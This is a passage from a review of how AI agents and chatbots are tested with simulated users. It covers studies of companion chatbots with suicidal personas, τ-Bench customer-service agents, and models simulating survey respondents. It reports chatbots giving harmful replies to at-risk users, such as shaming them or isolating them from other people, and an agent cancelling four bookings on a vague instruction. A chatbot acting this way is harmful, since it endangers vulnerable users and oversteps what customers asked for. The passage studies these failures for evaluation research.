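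| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The therapist character did no better than the bully character. The "Best Friend" averaged 10.6 harmful marks per conversation with users who had suicidal thoughts and 21.2 with those who had a plan, while GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Liao and colleagues add that the judge may simply react more strongly to explicit talk of a plan.

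The kinds of harm also varied by persona. Reserved men got more shaming replies, and bereaved elderly users were more often steered away from other people. This is some of the better evidence in these studies that varied users reveal more kinds of failure, although every kind was already on the list of nine. Because there was only one persona of each type, the results can't show whether age, gender or some other detail of the description made the difference.

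Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours but did not check the judge's marks on the conversations. Such a check would probably still show a large gap between the companion apps and the safest chatbots, but it might change the exact percentages.

The two studies seem to disagree about Replika. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies to actively suicidal users, while Liao and colleagues counted an average of 18 harmful marks per conversation with users who had a plan. The app may have changed between the tests. Liao and colleagues also used longer conversations and stricter scoring, in which one reply could receive several marks. The personas and the models playing them also differed, and Gemini's suicidal user may have given Replika fewer chances to reply harmfully than Gemma 3's did. Testing both sets of personas on the same version of the app, with the same judge,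 would help settle the question.

Testers could check their simulated conversations against records of real harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) collected chat logs from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Journalists had confirmed some of the events described. People who volunteer such logs are not typical users, and 19 is too few to estimate how common any failure is. But testers could still use the logs to see whether their simulated conversations go wrong in the same ways, and to look for failures that none of their simulated users produced.

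## Retail agents tested with simulated and human customers

Giving people and simulated users the same tasks and comparing what goes wrong is a more direct check on simulated users than logs of past harm. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, did this with a retail agent, a language model that talks to an online shop's customers and can change their orders. The simulated customers were about twice as polite as people and caused fewer failures. Results with simulated customers also predicted the agent's success much better for some groups of people than for others.

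### How τ-Bench scores a task

The tasks came from τ-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task gives the user written instructions. In one, a customer in Philadelphia wants to swap the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available, have any price difference put on a gift card, and know the total refund. The agent doesn't see these instructions, but it has the shop's policies and tools for reading and changing the order database.

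The agent succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the state the task specifies and the agent's messages include the required information. A program checks the messages by searching for the expected text. An agent that orders the right lamp and credits the gift card but never states the total fails.

This kind of scoring helps find unforeseen failures because the task writer needs to know the right result but doesn't need to imagine how the agent might get it wrong. However, it misses failures that don't change the result, such as insulting the customer while ordering the right lamp.

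### Eighteen tasks and about 340 people

GPT-4o was the agent in every conversation. To measure each task's difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues first had GPT-4o play both the agent and the customer five times. The number of successes, from none to five, gave six levels of difficulty, and the team took three tasks from each. They removed customers' names and hints about personality, such as "You are detail-oriented", so that these details would not influence how people or models played the customer.

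Most groups had about 40 participants. Those in India, Kenya and Nigeria were aged 18 to 34. In the United States, the team recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. Each participant did two harder and two easier tasks in a chat window.

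### The calibration error

Seshadri and colleagues wanted to know whether success with simulated users predicts success with people. Overall averages can hide large errors, because an overestimate on some tasks cancels an underestimate on others. The team therefore adapted a measure called expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulated usersᵢ|

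For each difficulty level *i*, this takes the absolute difference between the two success rates and weights it by wᵢ, the share of human conversations at that level.

Two levels from the US results show how the calibration error works. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time, a gap of 30.8 points. On tasks where it succeeded with simulated users 60 per cent of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0 per cent of the time, a gap of 21.0 points. With equal weights, the calibration error for these two levels is 25.9 points. If gaps in opposite directions offset each other, the average would be only 4.9 points, and the simulation would look quite accurate. Over all six levels, the calibration error for US participants was 15.1 points.

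Even a perfect simulation would not score zero here, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty precisely. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of completing a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8^5). The task then goes into the 0 per cent level, and people who behave exactly like the simulated users will seem to do better than predicted. This probably explains some of the success on the "impossible" tasks.

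### Results by dialect, age and country

| Participants | Agent's success with them | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
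| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. With simulated users, it averaged 50 per cent on the 18 tasks, because the team had chosen the tasks evenly from the six levels. The simulated average almost exactly matched the agent's success rate with speakers of Standard American English, but was more than ten points higher than its rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

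The difference between the two dialect groups remained after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Wording alone may not explain it, since the groups also differed by race and participants reported their own dialect. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at nearly 19 points, though the smaller group had only 22 people and about 88 conversations in total. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

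Seshadri and colleagues tried to improve the match by telling the model whom it was playing, with instructions such as "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India." The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. Telling simulated users to be less polite improved the match for African American Vernacular English speakers, Indians and Kenyans, but slightly worsened it for the other two groups. Testers therefore can't assume that adding a nationality to a persona makes it a better stand-in for people from that country.

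The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that upgraded its simulated users between two tests could easily mistake that nine-point difference for an improvement in its product.

### Failures with people and with simulated users

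Did people expose failures that simulated users missed? Seshadri and colleagues sorted the agent's errors into four types, and all four occurred with both.

| Error | With simulated users | Range across groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Right action, wrong details | 32.2% | 23.2–45.8% |
| Necessary action missing | 17.8% | 15.8–25.3% |
| Unnecessary action | 5.6% | 7.6–13.3% |
| Information missing or wrong | 31.4% | 12.2–23.6% |

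Unnecessary actions were rarer with simulated users than with any group of people, so a simulated test would understate that problem. However, the four error types are too broad to settle the question. Exchanging the wrong item counts as an error in the details whether the customer was vague or the agent misread a clear request.

In a second, more informative comparison, the team read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

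| Responsible for the failure | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| User | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

Seshadri and colleagues suggest that people make ambiguous requests, misunderstand things and only partly follow instructions, while simulated users state their requests more precisely. A developer who tested only with simulated users would learn a lot about the agent's own mistakes, but much less about how it copes with confused customers. Failing to cope with them is arguably a fault in the product too, even if the table lists it as a user error.

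The experiment itself may have caused some of the 28 failures. A participant might skim the instructions and ask for the wrong lamp, while a real customer presumably knows which lamp they want. But real customers also forget order numbers and misunderstand return policies, so the experiment's setup probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### The same test with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison on 165 τ-Bench tasks from both the shop and the airline, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three people played the customer on each task, and 31 language models played the customer on the same tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues call this "easy mode".

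The transcripts help explain why. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person returning an air purifier typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns, while the simulated user needed three. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while the simulated user apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway.

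Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 per cent of people's. About half of its messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15 per cent of people's. In the smaller study, Seshadri and colleagues had found that simulated and human messages were about the same length on average. Both findings can be true if people mix fragments with longer messages while a model writes about the same amount each time. Testing with such uniform messages can miss failures, because an agent can handle the average message well and still fail on a fragment.

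Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and customer ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. A model can predict success fairly well without sounding human. GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, but its calibration error was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 between groups of people. It could therefore be a reasonable guide to how often an agent succeeds but a poor guide to what goes wrong. Since even groups of people differed by 8.1 points, a good part of Seshadri and colleagues' 15.1 may be noise, although the two studies used different agents and difficulty levels.

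Zhou and colleagues may even have underestimated how messy people are. GPT-5 screened the human conversations and removed those in which the participant seemed to play the role badly. When a researcher checked 51 of its decisions, GPT-5 had rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that the researcher considered acceptable. If it was more likely to reject impatient or careless people, the remaining conversations make people look better behaved than they are.

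The comparison also casts doubt on τ-Bench's scoring. People said the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-Bench marked as failures. In a third of the conversations it marked as successes, they said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Asking the simulated customer to rate the agent instead doesn't solve this, because GPT-5.1 gave higher marks than people did for overall performance and much higher marks for seeming human. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives another example of lenient rating. A user wanted a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. The simulated user rated an agent that delivered image files and one that supplied only prompts for making them about equally.

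### Customers who lose interest

Every customer in these two studies had an assigned goal, and the simulated customers in τ-Bench end the conversation only once they have met their goal. Real customers can decide that they don't want the product. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied such decisions using 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid.

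Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three places each, gave a model the real conversation so far, and had it write the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers who eventually bought, and 0.40 points higher for those who didn't. Where a real parent had written "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?" Among non-buyers, 25.1 per cent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones.

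After the model was told that it could be bored or impatient, the simulated non-buyers were now only 0.10 steps too keen, but the simulated buyers were 0.19 steps not keen enough. The difference between the groups had hardly changed, and Chen concludes that better prompting can't fix the problem.

That conclusion goes too far, because even a perfect simulation would show this kind of difference. Suppose that at some point in a conversation, half of all customers say they are busy and leave, while the other half ask the price and go on to buy. A perfect simulation has no information about which kind of customer it is simulating, so it gives each reply half the time. On average, it will seem more interested than the customers who left and less interested than those who bought. The model that was allowed to act bored showed roughly this pattern, and its average error over all customers was close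 to zero.

Chen's results for sales pressure are harder to dismiss because they include both buyers and non-buyers. After a sales pitch, 45 per cent of real customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 75 per cent of simulated ones. A company that tested a pushy sales agent on these simulated customers could conclude that pushiness works and miss that it was putting real customers off.

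Evidence from ordinary shopping is mixed. *CustomerSim* (2026), a test with 360 shopper personas and 468 products, also found that simulated shoppers were too lenient, and that a salesperson's tone could sway them into buying something unsuitable. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), Sun, Lu and colleagues had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave the same tasks to a simulated version of each person. The simulated shoppers scored 0.9 out of 1 for matching people's decisions on whether to buy, but chose the same product only about 2 per cent of the time. The 0.9 is less impressive if most people bought something. If nine in ten did, a simulated shopper that always bought would score 0.95 on this measure.

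### Copying how real people write

The simplest remedy for models that are too polite and too clear is to prompt them to behave differently. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human rate of 11 per cent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human rate of 6 per cent, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The test covered only one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might work. Models can follow a persona in some respects. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), the leading models acted fully in line with an assigned trait in up to 84.7 per cent of tasks, even though the persona never named the trait. They were much less consistent when the same trait had to show in four different kinds of interaction.

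In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) based simulated users on real people. They built 7,275 profiles from people's conversations with GPT-4o in WildChat, a public collection. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, usually with examples from the person's own messages. One instruction is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, and its examples include "hmm i think the older people". The examples show the model how strongly to apply each habit, so that it doesn't turn the person into a caricature.

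Simulated users need examples to follow because they can otherwise portray emotion unrealistically. Some τ-Bench tasks tell the simulated user to be "extremely distraught". GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset, while Llama 3 added stage directions about sobbing. When the researchers removed such instructions from the retail tasks, the agent's average success rose from 61.4 to 68.4 per cent, so these unrealistic portrayals accounted for some of the original test's difficulty.

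To check the profiles, a judge model compared simulated conversations with real ones on five aspects of behaviour. With profiles, the share of matches rose from 24.2 to 45.3 per cent. Both figures are raised by technical knowledge, which matched 93 per cent of the time with or without a profile. On the other four aspects, the average rose from about 7 to 33 per cent, a big improvement, but the simulated users still usually didn't behave like the people they were copying.

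Zhu, Tan and colleagues then gave randomly chosen profiles to simulated customers in τ-Bench. The agent's average success fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. These are small changes, since the result for a single user model varied by an average of 8.0 points (airline) or 5.9 points (retail) between three random draws of profiles. The transcripts are more interesting. The researchers read conversations in which the agent had succeeded with a plain simulated user but failed with a copied style, and found three patterns:

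- **Lost information.** The plain user named two bookings to cancel. A terse one told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four.
- **A misread message.** A user who wanted compensation wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS" in capitals. The agent took this as a request to cancel the booking.
- **A user who gave in.** The task was to insist on a refund five times and then leave the booking alone. A hesitant user agreed to cancel it at the first attempt.

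Nobody designed the profiles to cause these failures, so this is some of the best evidence so far that varied users can expose problems not on a tester's list. The cancelled bookings are especially useful to know about, because an agent should surely check before cancelling four flights on a vague instruction. The case where the user gave in is less convincing, because the simulated user had failed to follow its script. The researchers' prompt had told it to give the copied style the "HIGHEST priority". Chance may also have produced some of these failures, as the agent's success varied between runs even with plain users. Reading the cases where the agent failed with the plain user but succeeded with the copied style would have helped to show how many were due to chance.

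Simulated users based on real ones also reproduce the gaps in the source data. WildChat's users are mostly young, and only 38 profiles were available for people aged 55 or over. Seshadri and colleagues' results were worst for older speakers of African American Vernacular English, and WildChat probably contains very few of them.

### Personas aimed at named failures

A company launching a new product may have no customer conversations to copy, but it usually has business records. Shea, Lu and colleagues (2025) build simulated users from material such as profiles of ideal customers, product catalogues and lists of common questions. This should make the simulated users better informed about the business. But ideal customers are unlikely to cause trouble, and the company already has answers to the common questions.

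In *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Zhang, Ling and colleagues describe a method that deliberately includes troublesome customers. They turn the operating figures of businesses that sell through a platform into personas with seven adjustable personality traits. Their tests used synthetic figures made to resemble real ones. They also wrote ten difficult types of user to target five ways they expected an agent to fail.

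They chose the user types by a procedure called greedy set cover, which repeatedly picks the type that could trigger the most failures not yet covered. Suppose one type could trigger failures A, B and C, another C and D, and a third D and E. The procedure picks the first type, then the third, because the third covers both remaining failures and the second covers only D.

The method worked well as a test of known weaknesses. A basic agent failed with 61 per cent of the difficult personas, and one that reasoned step by step failed with 50 per cent. Agents that kept a running record of the state of the conversation reached the goal 75 to 77 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues used the results for each kind of failure to choose which agent to adopt. The personality settings were less predictable, though many had large effects on behaviour. Only 19 per cent of the measured relationships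 between a trait and a behaviour were strongly linear, so doubling the change in a trait often didn't double its effect.

The procedure for selecting simulated users gives no reason to expect that they will reveal failures beyond the five named ones, because a type of user that triggered only an unlisted failure would add nothing to the coverage. The conversations are open-ended, so a difficult customer could still cause other failures by accident. But a report organised around five kinds of failure has no obvious place to record them.

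*A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) varied 23 features of simulated users over 64,698 conversations and found a spread of 15.8 percentage points in how often users reached their goals. Some users had a harder time than others, but success rates alone don't show whether they ran into different problems or the same few.

There is some evidence that a search can move beyond the ideas it starts with. The search in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* began with four behaviours: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. The successful programs added others, such as revealing information a little at a time and sending messages in bursts. But real conversations guided that search, while a search that rewards only the five expected failures has nothing outside that list to guide it.

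Zhang and colleagues could use their method to run a fairly simple test. They would design the difficult users around four of the five failures, keep the fifth hidden, and count how often it still appeared. They would then run the same agent with an equal number of varied users not aimed at any failure, to see whether the targeting had helped or hindered finding the fifth.

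## Survey simulations: errors that several models share

In most of the tests so far, one language model played all the users. The retail studies found that many models play customers who are too polite and cooperative, so it's unclear how much a tester gains by mixing models. Mixing should partly cancel errors that differ from model to model, but it won't remove errors that all the models share, and their agreement will make those wrong answers look reliable.

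Opinion surveys are a good way to check this because researchers already have many real answers. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, then compared their answers with those of real people in those countries. The models shared more than half of the error.

Earlier work on factual questions gave some reason to expect this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Random wrong choices would match a third of the time, but some agreement above that is expected because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The greater concern is that more accurate models shared more of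 their errors, even when they came from different companies. A tester who picks the best model from each company may therefore get models whose errors are less independent than expected.

### Three estimates and their spread

Zerhoudi writes each model's estimate as

estimate = human value + shared error + model-specific error

The shared error is the average error of all the models on that question. The model-specific error is one model's estimate minus the models' average estimate, so the model-specific errors on a question always add up to zero.

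Suppose 40 per cent of people in a country agree with a statement, and three models estimate 55, 60 and 65 per cent. Their mean is 60, so the shared error is 20 points and the model-specific errors are −5, 0 and +5. Disagreement, measured as the average distance from the models' mean, is (5 + 0 + 5)/3, or 3.3 points. If the models had estimated 35, 40 and 45 per cent, their mean would be correct, but the disagreement would still be 3.3 points. A tester with no human answers can't tell from the models' disagreement whether the shared error is 20 points or zero.

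Some of the shared error can disappear when the tester compares two countries. Suppose 30 per cent of people in a second country agree, and the models again overestimate by 20 points on average.

| | Real people | Model A | Model B | Model C | Models' average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 40 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 3.3 |
| Second country | 30 | 52 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 1.3 |
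| Difference | 10 | 3 | 10 | 17 | 10 | 4.7 |

The 20-point overestimate is in both rows, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This works only if the shared error is the same in both countries. If the models overestimated the second country by 10 points on average, with estimates of 42, 40 and 38, their average estimate of the difference between the countries would be 20 points instead of 10. The disagreement would still be 4.7.

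Disagreement among the models is therefore only an indirect sign that their average may be wrong. When their estimates vary widely, the average of a few is more likely to be far from the truth, as with any small set of noisy measurements. But a large constant error can hide this pattern in estimates for one country, because it makes the average wrong even when the models agree closely. Subtracting one country's estimate from another's removes the constant error, so disagreement is a better guide to the error that remains.

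### Six models and 12 countries

The six models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Mistral, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The human answers came from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. Each model answered every question repeatedly as a randomly chosen person from the country, and the share of its responses that gave each answer was its estimate for that answer.

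Zerhoudi called the models' average invalid if it was more than 10 percentage points from the human figure, after allowing for sampling error on both sides. If the sampling error was too large to tell, Zerhoudi called the average unresolved.

The models shared 58 per cent of the error variance, a measure based on squared errors, and 65 per cent of that shared part was constant across countries. About 38 per cent of the total error variance (0.58 × 0.65) would therefore cancel in a comparison between countries. Roughly another fifth was shared by the models but varied by country.

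A little of the 58 per cent arises by chance. Even if six models erred independently, their average error would rarely be exactly zero, so about a sixth of the variance (17 per cent) would count as shared, which is still well below the actual figure.

The split also suggests that mixing models removes only part of the bias of any one. Averaging removes the model-specific part, so the typical error of the six-model average is about three quarters of a single model's (√0.58 = 0.76). Adding more models of the same kind would help only slightly. If every pair of models shares errors to the same degree, even an unlimited number would lower the figure only to about 0.70.

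### Disagreement as a warning sign

Researchers had already used disagreement between models to detect errors on factual questions without knowing the right answers, as in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026). Zerhoudi tested the idea on population estimates and measured the result with AUC, the chance that models disagree more on a randomly chosen invalid estimate than on a randomly chosen valid one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Disagreement scored 0.87 for differences between countries and 0.71 for single countries, as expected if constant error cancels out in the differences.

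The AUC of 0.87 may overstate how well the method works, because it includes answer options that hardly anyone chooses. For those options, the models' estimates and the public's actual share can all be near zero, which makes both disagreement and error small even if the models are poor at predicting public opinion. When Zerhoudi kept only the option that the models chose most often for each question, AUC fell to 0.61 for differences and 0.35 for single countries.

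A score below 0.5 means closer agreement went with worse estimates. This could happen if all the models choose one popular answer far more often than people do. Zerhoudi cautions that using the models' own answers to select the option may have contributed to the result. Still, the most popular answer is often the one a researcher cares about, and agreement among models seems poor evidence that they have estimated it correctly.

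Disagreement between models also predicted errors no better than the variation between repeated answers from the same model, when that variation was averaged over all six models (AUC 0.88). For five of the six models taken alone, however, the variation in a model's own answers predicted its errors barely better than chance (AUC 0.51 to 0.58), while disagreement with the other models scored 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates. A tester with one model therefore has a much weaker warning of errors than a tester with six.

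### Correcting estimates with human answers

If the models make much the same error in every country, human answers from some countries should help correct the models' estimates for the others. Zerhoudi calculated the models' average error for each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The mean error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Using corrections from unrelated questions instead typically raised the error to 24.6 points, so the improvement came from knowing the bias on each question.

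As the theory predicted, the correction helped more when the error was more constant across countries. It reduced the error by 12.3 points in the third of questions with the most constant error and by 1.9 points in the third with the least. It did not change how much the models disagreed, because subtracting the same number from every model's estimate leaves the distances between them unchanged.

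An average error of 12.9 points is still larger than the 10 points allowed for a valid estimate. The method also needs human answers to the same question from another source, and a company testing a new product usually won't have them.

Another option is to use disagreement to decide where to spend money on human research. Zerhoudi ranked all the differences between countries by disagreement and simulated sending the most disputed fifth to human researchers. Among the remaining differences that could be classified, the invalid share fell from 63.7 to 54.8 per cent, which is still more than half. About half of the differences left to the models were unresolved and are not counted in these percentages.

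Combining models has worked better in forecasting. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of events on a prediction market. Two methods that weighted each model based on past outcomes did better than any individual model and better than simpler methods such as taking the mean. Forecasting questions eventually have known answers, so a developer can learn which models to trust, but nobody has a comparable record of which simulated users are right about a product that hasn't launched.

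### Why more draws do not remove bias

Asking one model more times is cheaper than adding models, but it addresses a different problem. For the average of *n* independent draws,

expected squared error = bias² + variance/*n*

More draws reduce the sampling error but not the bias. Suppose a model answers yes 60 per cent of the time when simulating people from a country where 40 per cent would say yes. The standard error is 4.9 percentage points with 100 draws and 0.5 with 10,000, but the estimate still centres on 60 per cent. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) warns that standard errors calculated from simulated respondents leave out this bias, so a very large simulated survey can look extremely precise and still be 20 points off.

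On questions with ordered answers, such as a scale from "agree" to "disagree", Zerhoudi found that bias made up most of the models' squared error. Random variation between draws accounted for 9 per cent of the error for one model and about 1 per cent or less for the other five, so even unlimited draws would hardly have reduced the error of those five.

Running one persona many times is also a poor substitute for surveying many people who fit its description. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the details of one real participant in the European Social Survey. Real participants with similar details still gave varied answers. When a model answered repeatedly as the same persona, its answers showed only 12 per cent as much variation as the participants' details left unexplained.

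### Simulated people and a lookup table

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether two Claude models and two versions of Meta's Llama capture how individuals differ. If they do, a tester might accept some bias in a country's average. The test used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. Each model received a real person's demographic details and predicted that person's answer.

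The main comparison was with a lookup table, which gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. The researchers built it from half of the survey respondents and tested it on people from the other half.

| Method | Correct on US attitudes | Correct on world values |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
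| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

None of the models beat the table. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did better still on the US questions, at 62.2 per cent.

The world-values results look worse than they are, because many of those questions use a ten-point scale and a prediction of 7 counts as wrong if the person said 8. On average, the best model was off by 1.83 points and the table by 1.74. The table had the advantage of being built from thousands of real answers to the same questions. It is a fair comparison where such data exist, but a company can't build one for a product that nobody has used.

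When asked for probabilities instead of a single answer, the models matched the overall distribution of US opinion quite well. A tester who checked only this distribution could conclude that the simulation worked, even though the models were no better than a table at predicting individuals.

### Differences that real groups do not have

The models also made simulated people's answers depend too heavily on their demographics. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent in the models' answers. On whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, the gap between people with different levels of education was less than 5 percentage points among real people and 74 points in the simulation.

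Chen and colleagues counted a split as spurious if real groups differed by at most 10 points and simulated ones by at least 25. On the world-values questions, spurious splits appeared in 28 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 41 per cent for other models. A company relying on these answers might design separate products for groups that want much the same thing.

Some of these splits could be due to chance. The human figures came from the full surveys, but the simulated ones came from about 100 respondents per question. If 30 per cent of people in every group hold some view, and a sample of 100 is divided equally among seven groups, the highest and lowest groups in the sample will typically be about 30 points apart. Even a perfect simulation could produce a fair number of spurious splits. The most extreme examples are too large to explain this way, but the overall rates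 may be too high.

Suchecki and Florès avoided this problem by comparing equal numbers of people and simulated respondents, and found the same tendency. Persona details, including personal values as well as demographics, accounted for 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's answers as in people's, and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Since the two studies tested different models on different surveys, many models seem to exaggerate the links between who people are and what they think. Adding more detail to a persona may make its answers more predictable without making them more like a real person's.

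Larger models did not fix this. Chen and colleagues found that the larger Claude and Llama models generally exaggerated the effect of demographics more than the smaller ones did. The larger Llama predicted individuals better than the smaller one, but no better than the lookup table. In Zerhoudi's test, the invalid share was 63.2 per cent for GPT-4o and the large Mistral model, and 63.6 per cent for the smaller models. None of these studies tested the strongest models now available, so newer models may do better, but size alone is not a good reason to expect that.

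### From survey answers to product tests

These experiments used one-shot answers to opinion questions, and Zerhoudi says that interactive tasks need separate evidence. A small check on conversations in which people were asked to donate to charity does not settle the matter, because all the models overstated people's engagement too uniformly to test whether disagreement between the models predicted the errors.

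A search for failures also differs from a survey because it doesn't depend on an average. If a customer played by only one of six models exposes a fault, the tester has still found it. Differences between models are therefore useful, which is a good reason to mix them. But if all six models play customers who patiently answer every question, none will expose a fault that appears only when a customer loses patience, and the tester will see no disagreement to investigate.

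Companies often compare two versions of a product, and a shared bias might cancel out in that comparison, as it did between countries. If simulated customers are too patient with both versions by the same amount, the estimated difference between them could still be right. That assumption needs testing, because the bias may depend on what each version does.

Liang Chen's matchmaking study found that simulated customers were too interested in buying whether Claude or DeepSeek played them, and by almost the same amount, so changing the model did not help. The share of simulated customers who seemed to be considering a purchase was about 30 percentage points too high after a sales pitch, but only about 1 point too high after a neutral question. Comparing a pushy sales agent with a gentle one would therefore leave nearly all of the 30-point error in the result.

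Errors can also make a real difference look too small. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify studied 417 past experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown random groups of visitors different headlines for the same article. Headlines phrased as questions reduced the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's predictions also showed a reduction, but of only 0.045 points, or 39 per cent of the real effect. Comparing headlines cancels an error that raises every prediction by the same amount, but not one that shrinks the differences between headlines.

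Persson and colleagues then used human results from other experiments to adjust the predictions. The two more flexible methods raised the estimated effect to 0.072 and 0.079 points. Persson and colleagues say this closes the gap, because the remaining difference could be due to chance, but the estimates are still only 62 and 68 per cent of the human effect. They also warn that success on past experiments can't guarantee success on a new kind of change.

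Simulated comparisons can also show effects that human studies did not find. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also gave statistically significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. Hullman and colleagues see simulation as useful for choosing which designs and hypotheses to test on people. A product team could likewise use it to narrow ten versions down to two or three before testing those with real customers.

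## What diversity scores measured in these cases, and what they missed

Researchers usually use a diversity score to judge whether a panel of simulated users is varied enough. The main studies measured quite different things, and few compared their simulated users with real people.

| Case | What varied | Main scores | Compared with people? | Distinct failures counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitron, Ataei and colleagues | How the model wrote the personas, and how extreme they were | Hull volume, distance to centroid, silhouette score | Only with an average from earlier interviews | No, only needs per user |
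| Persona Generators, Paglieri and colleagues | The code that writes the personas | Six measures of spread in questionnaire answers | Only on personality answers | No |
| PersonaTeaming, Deng and colleagues | The persona added to each attack | Variety of wording, attack success rate | No | No |
| EmoAgent, Qiu and colleagues | Mental health condition, chatbot character, reply style | Change in clinical scores; no diversity score | No | No |
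| Retail agent, Seshadri and colleagues | Whether people or a model played the customer | Calibration error; no diversity score | Yes | Only four broad types of error |
| Retail and airline agent, Zhou and colleagues | Which of 31 models, or which people, played the customer | Index of resemblance to people | Yes | No |

None of these studies tested the same product with a more varied panel and a less varied one and counted the kinds of failure each panel found. The two with the most human data measured how closely simulated customers resembled real people, which is different from measuring how varied those customers were.

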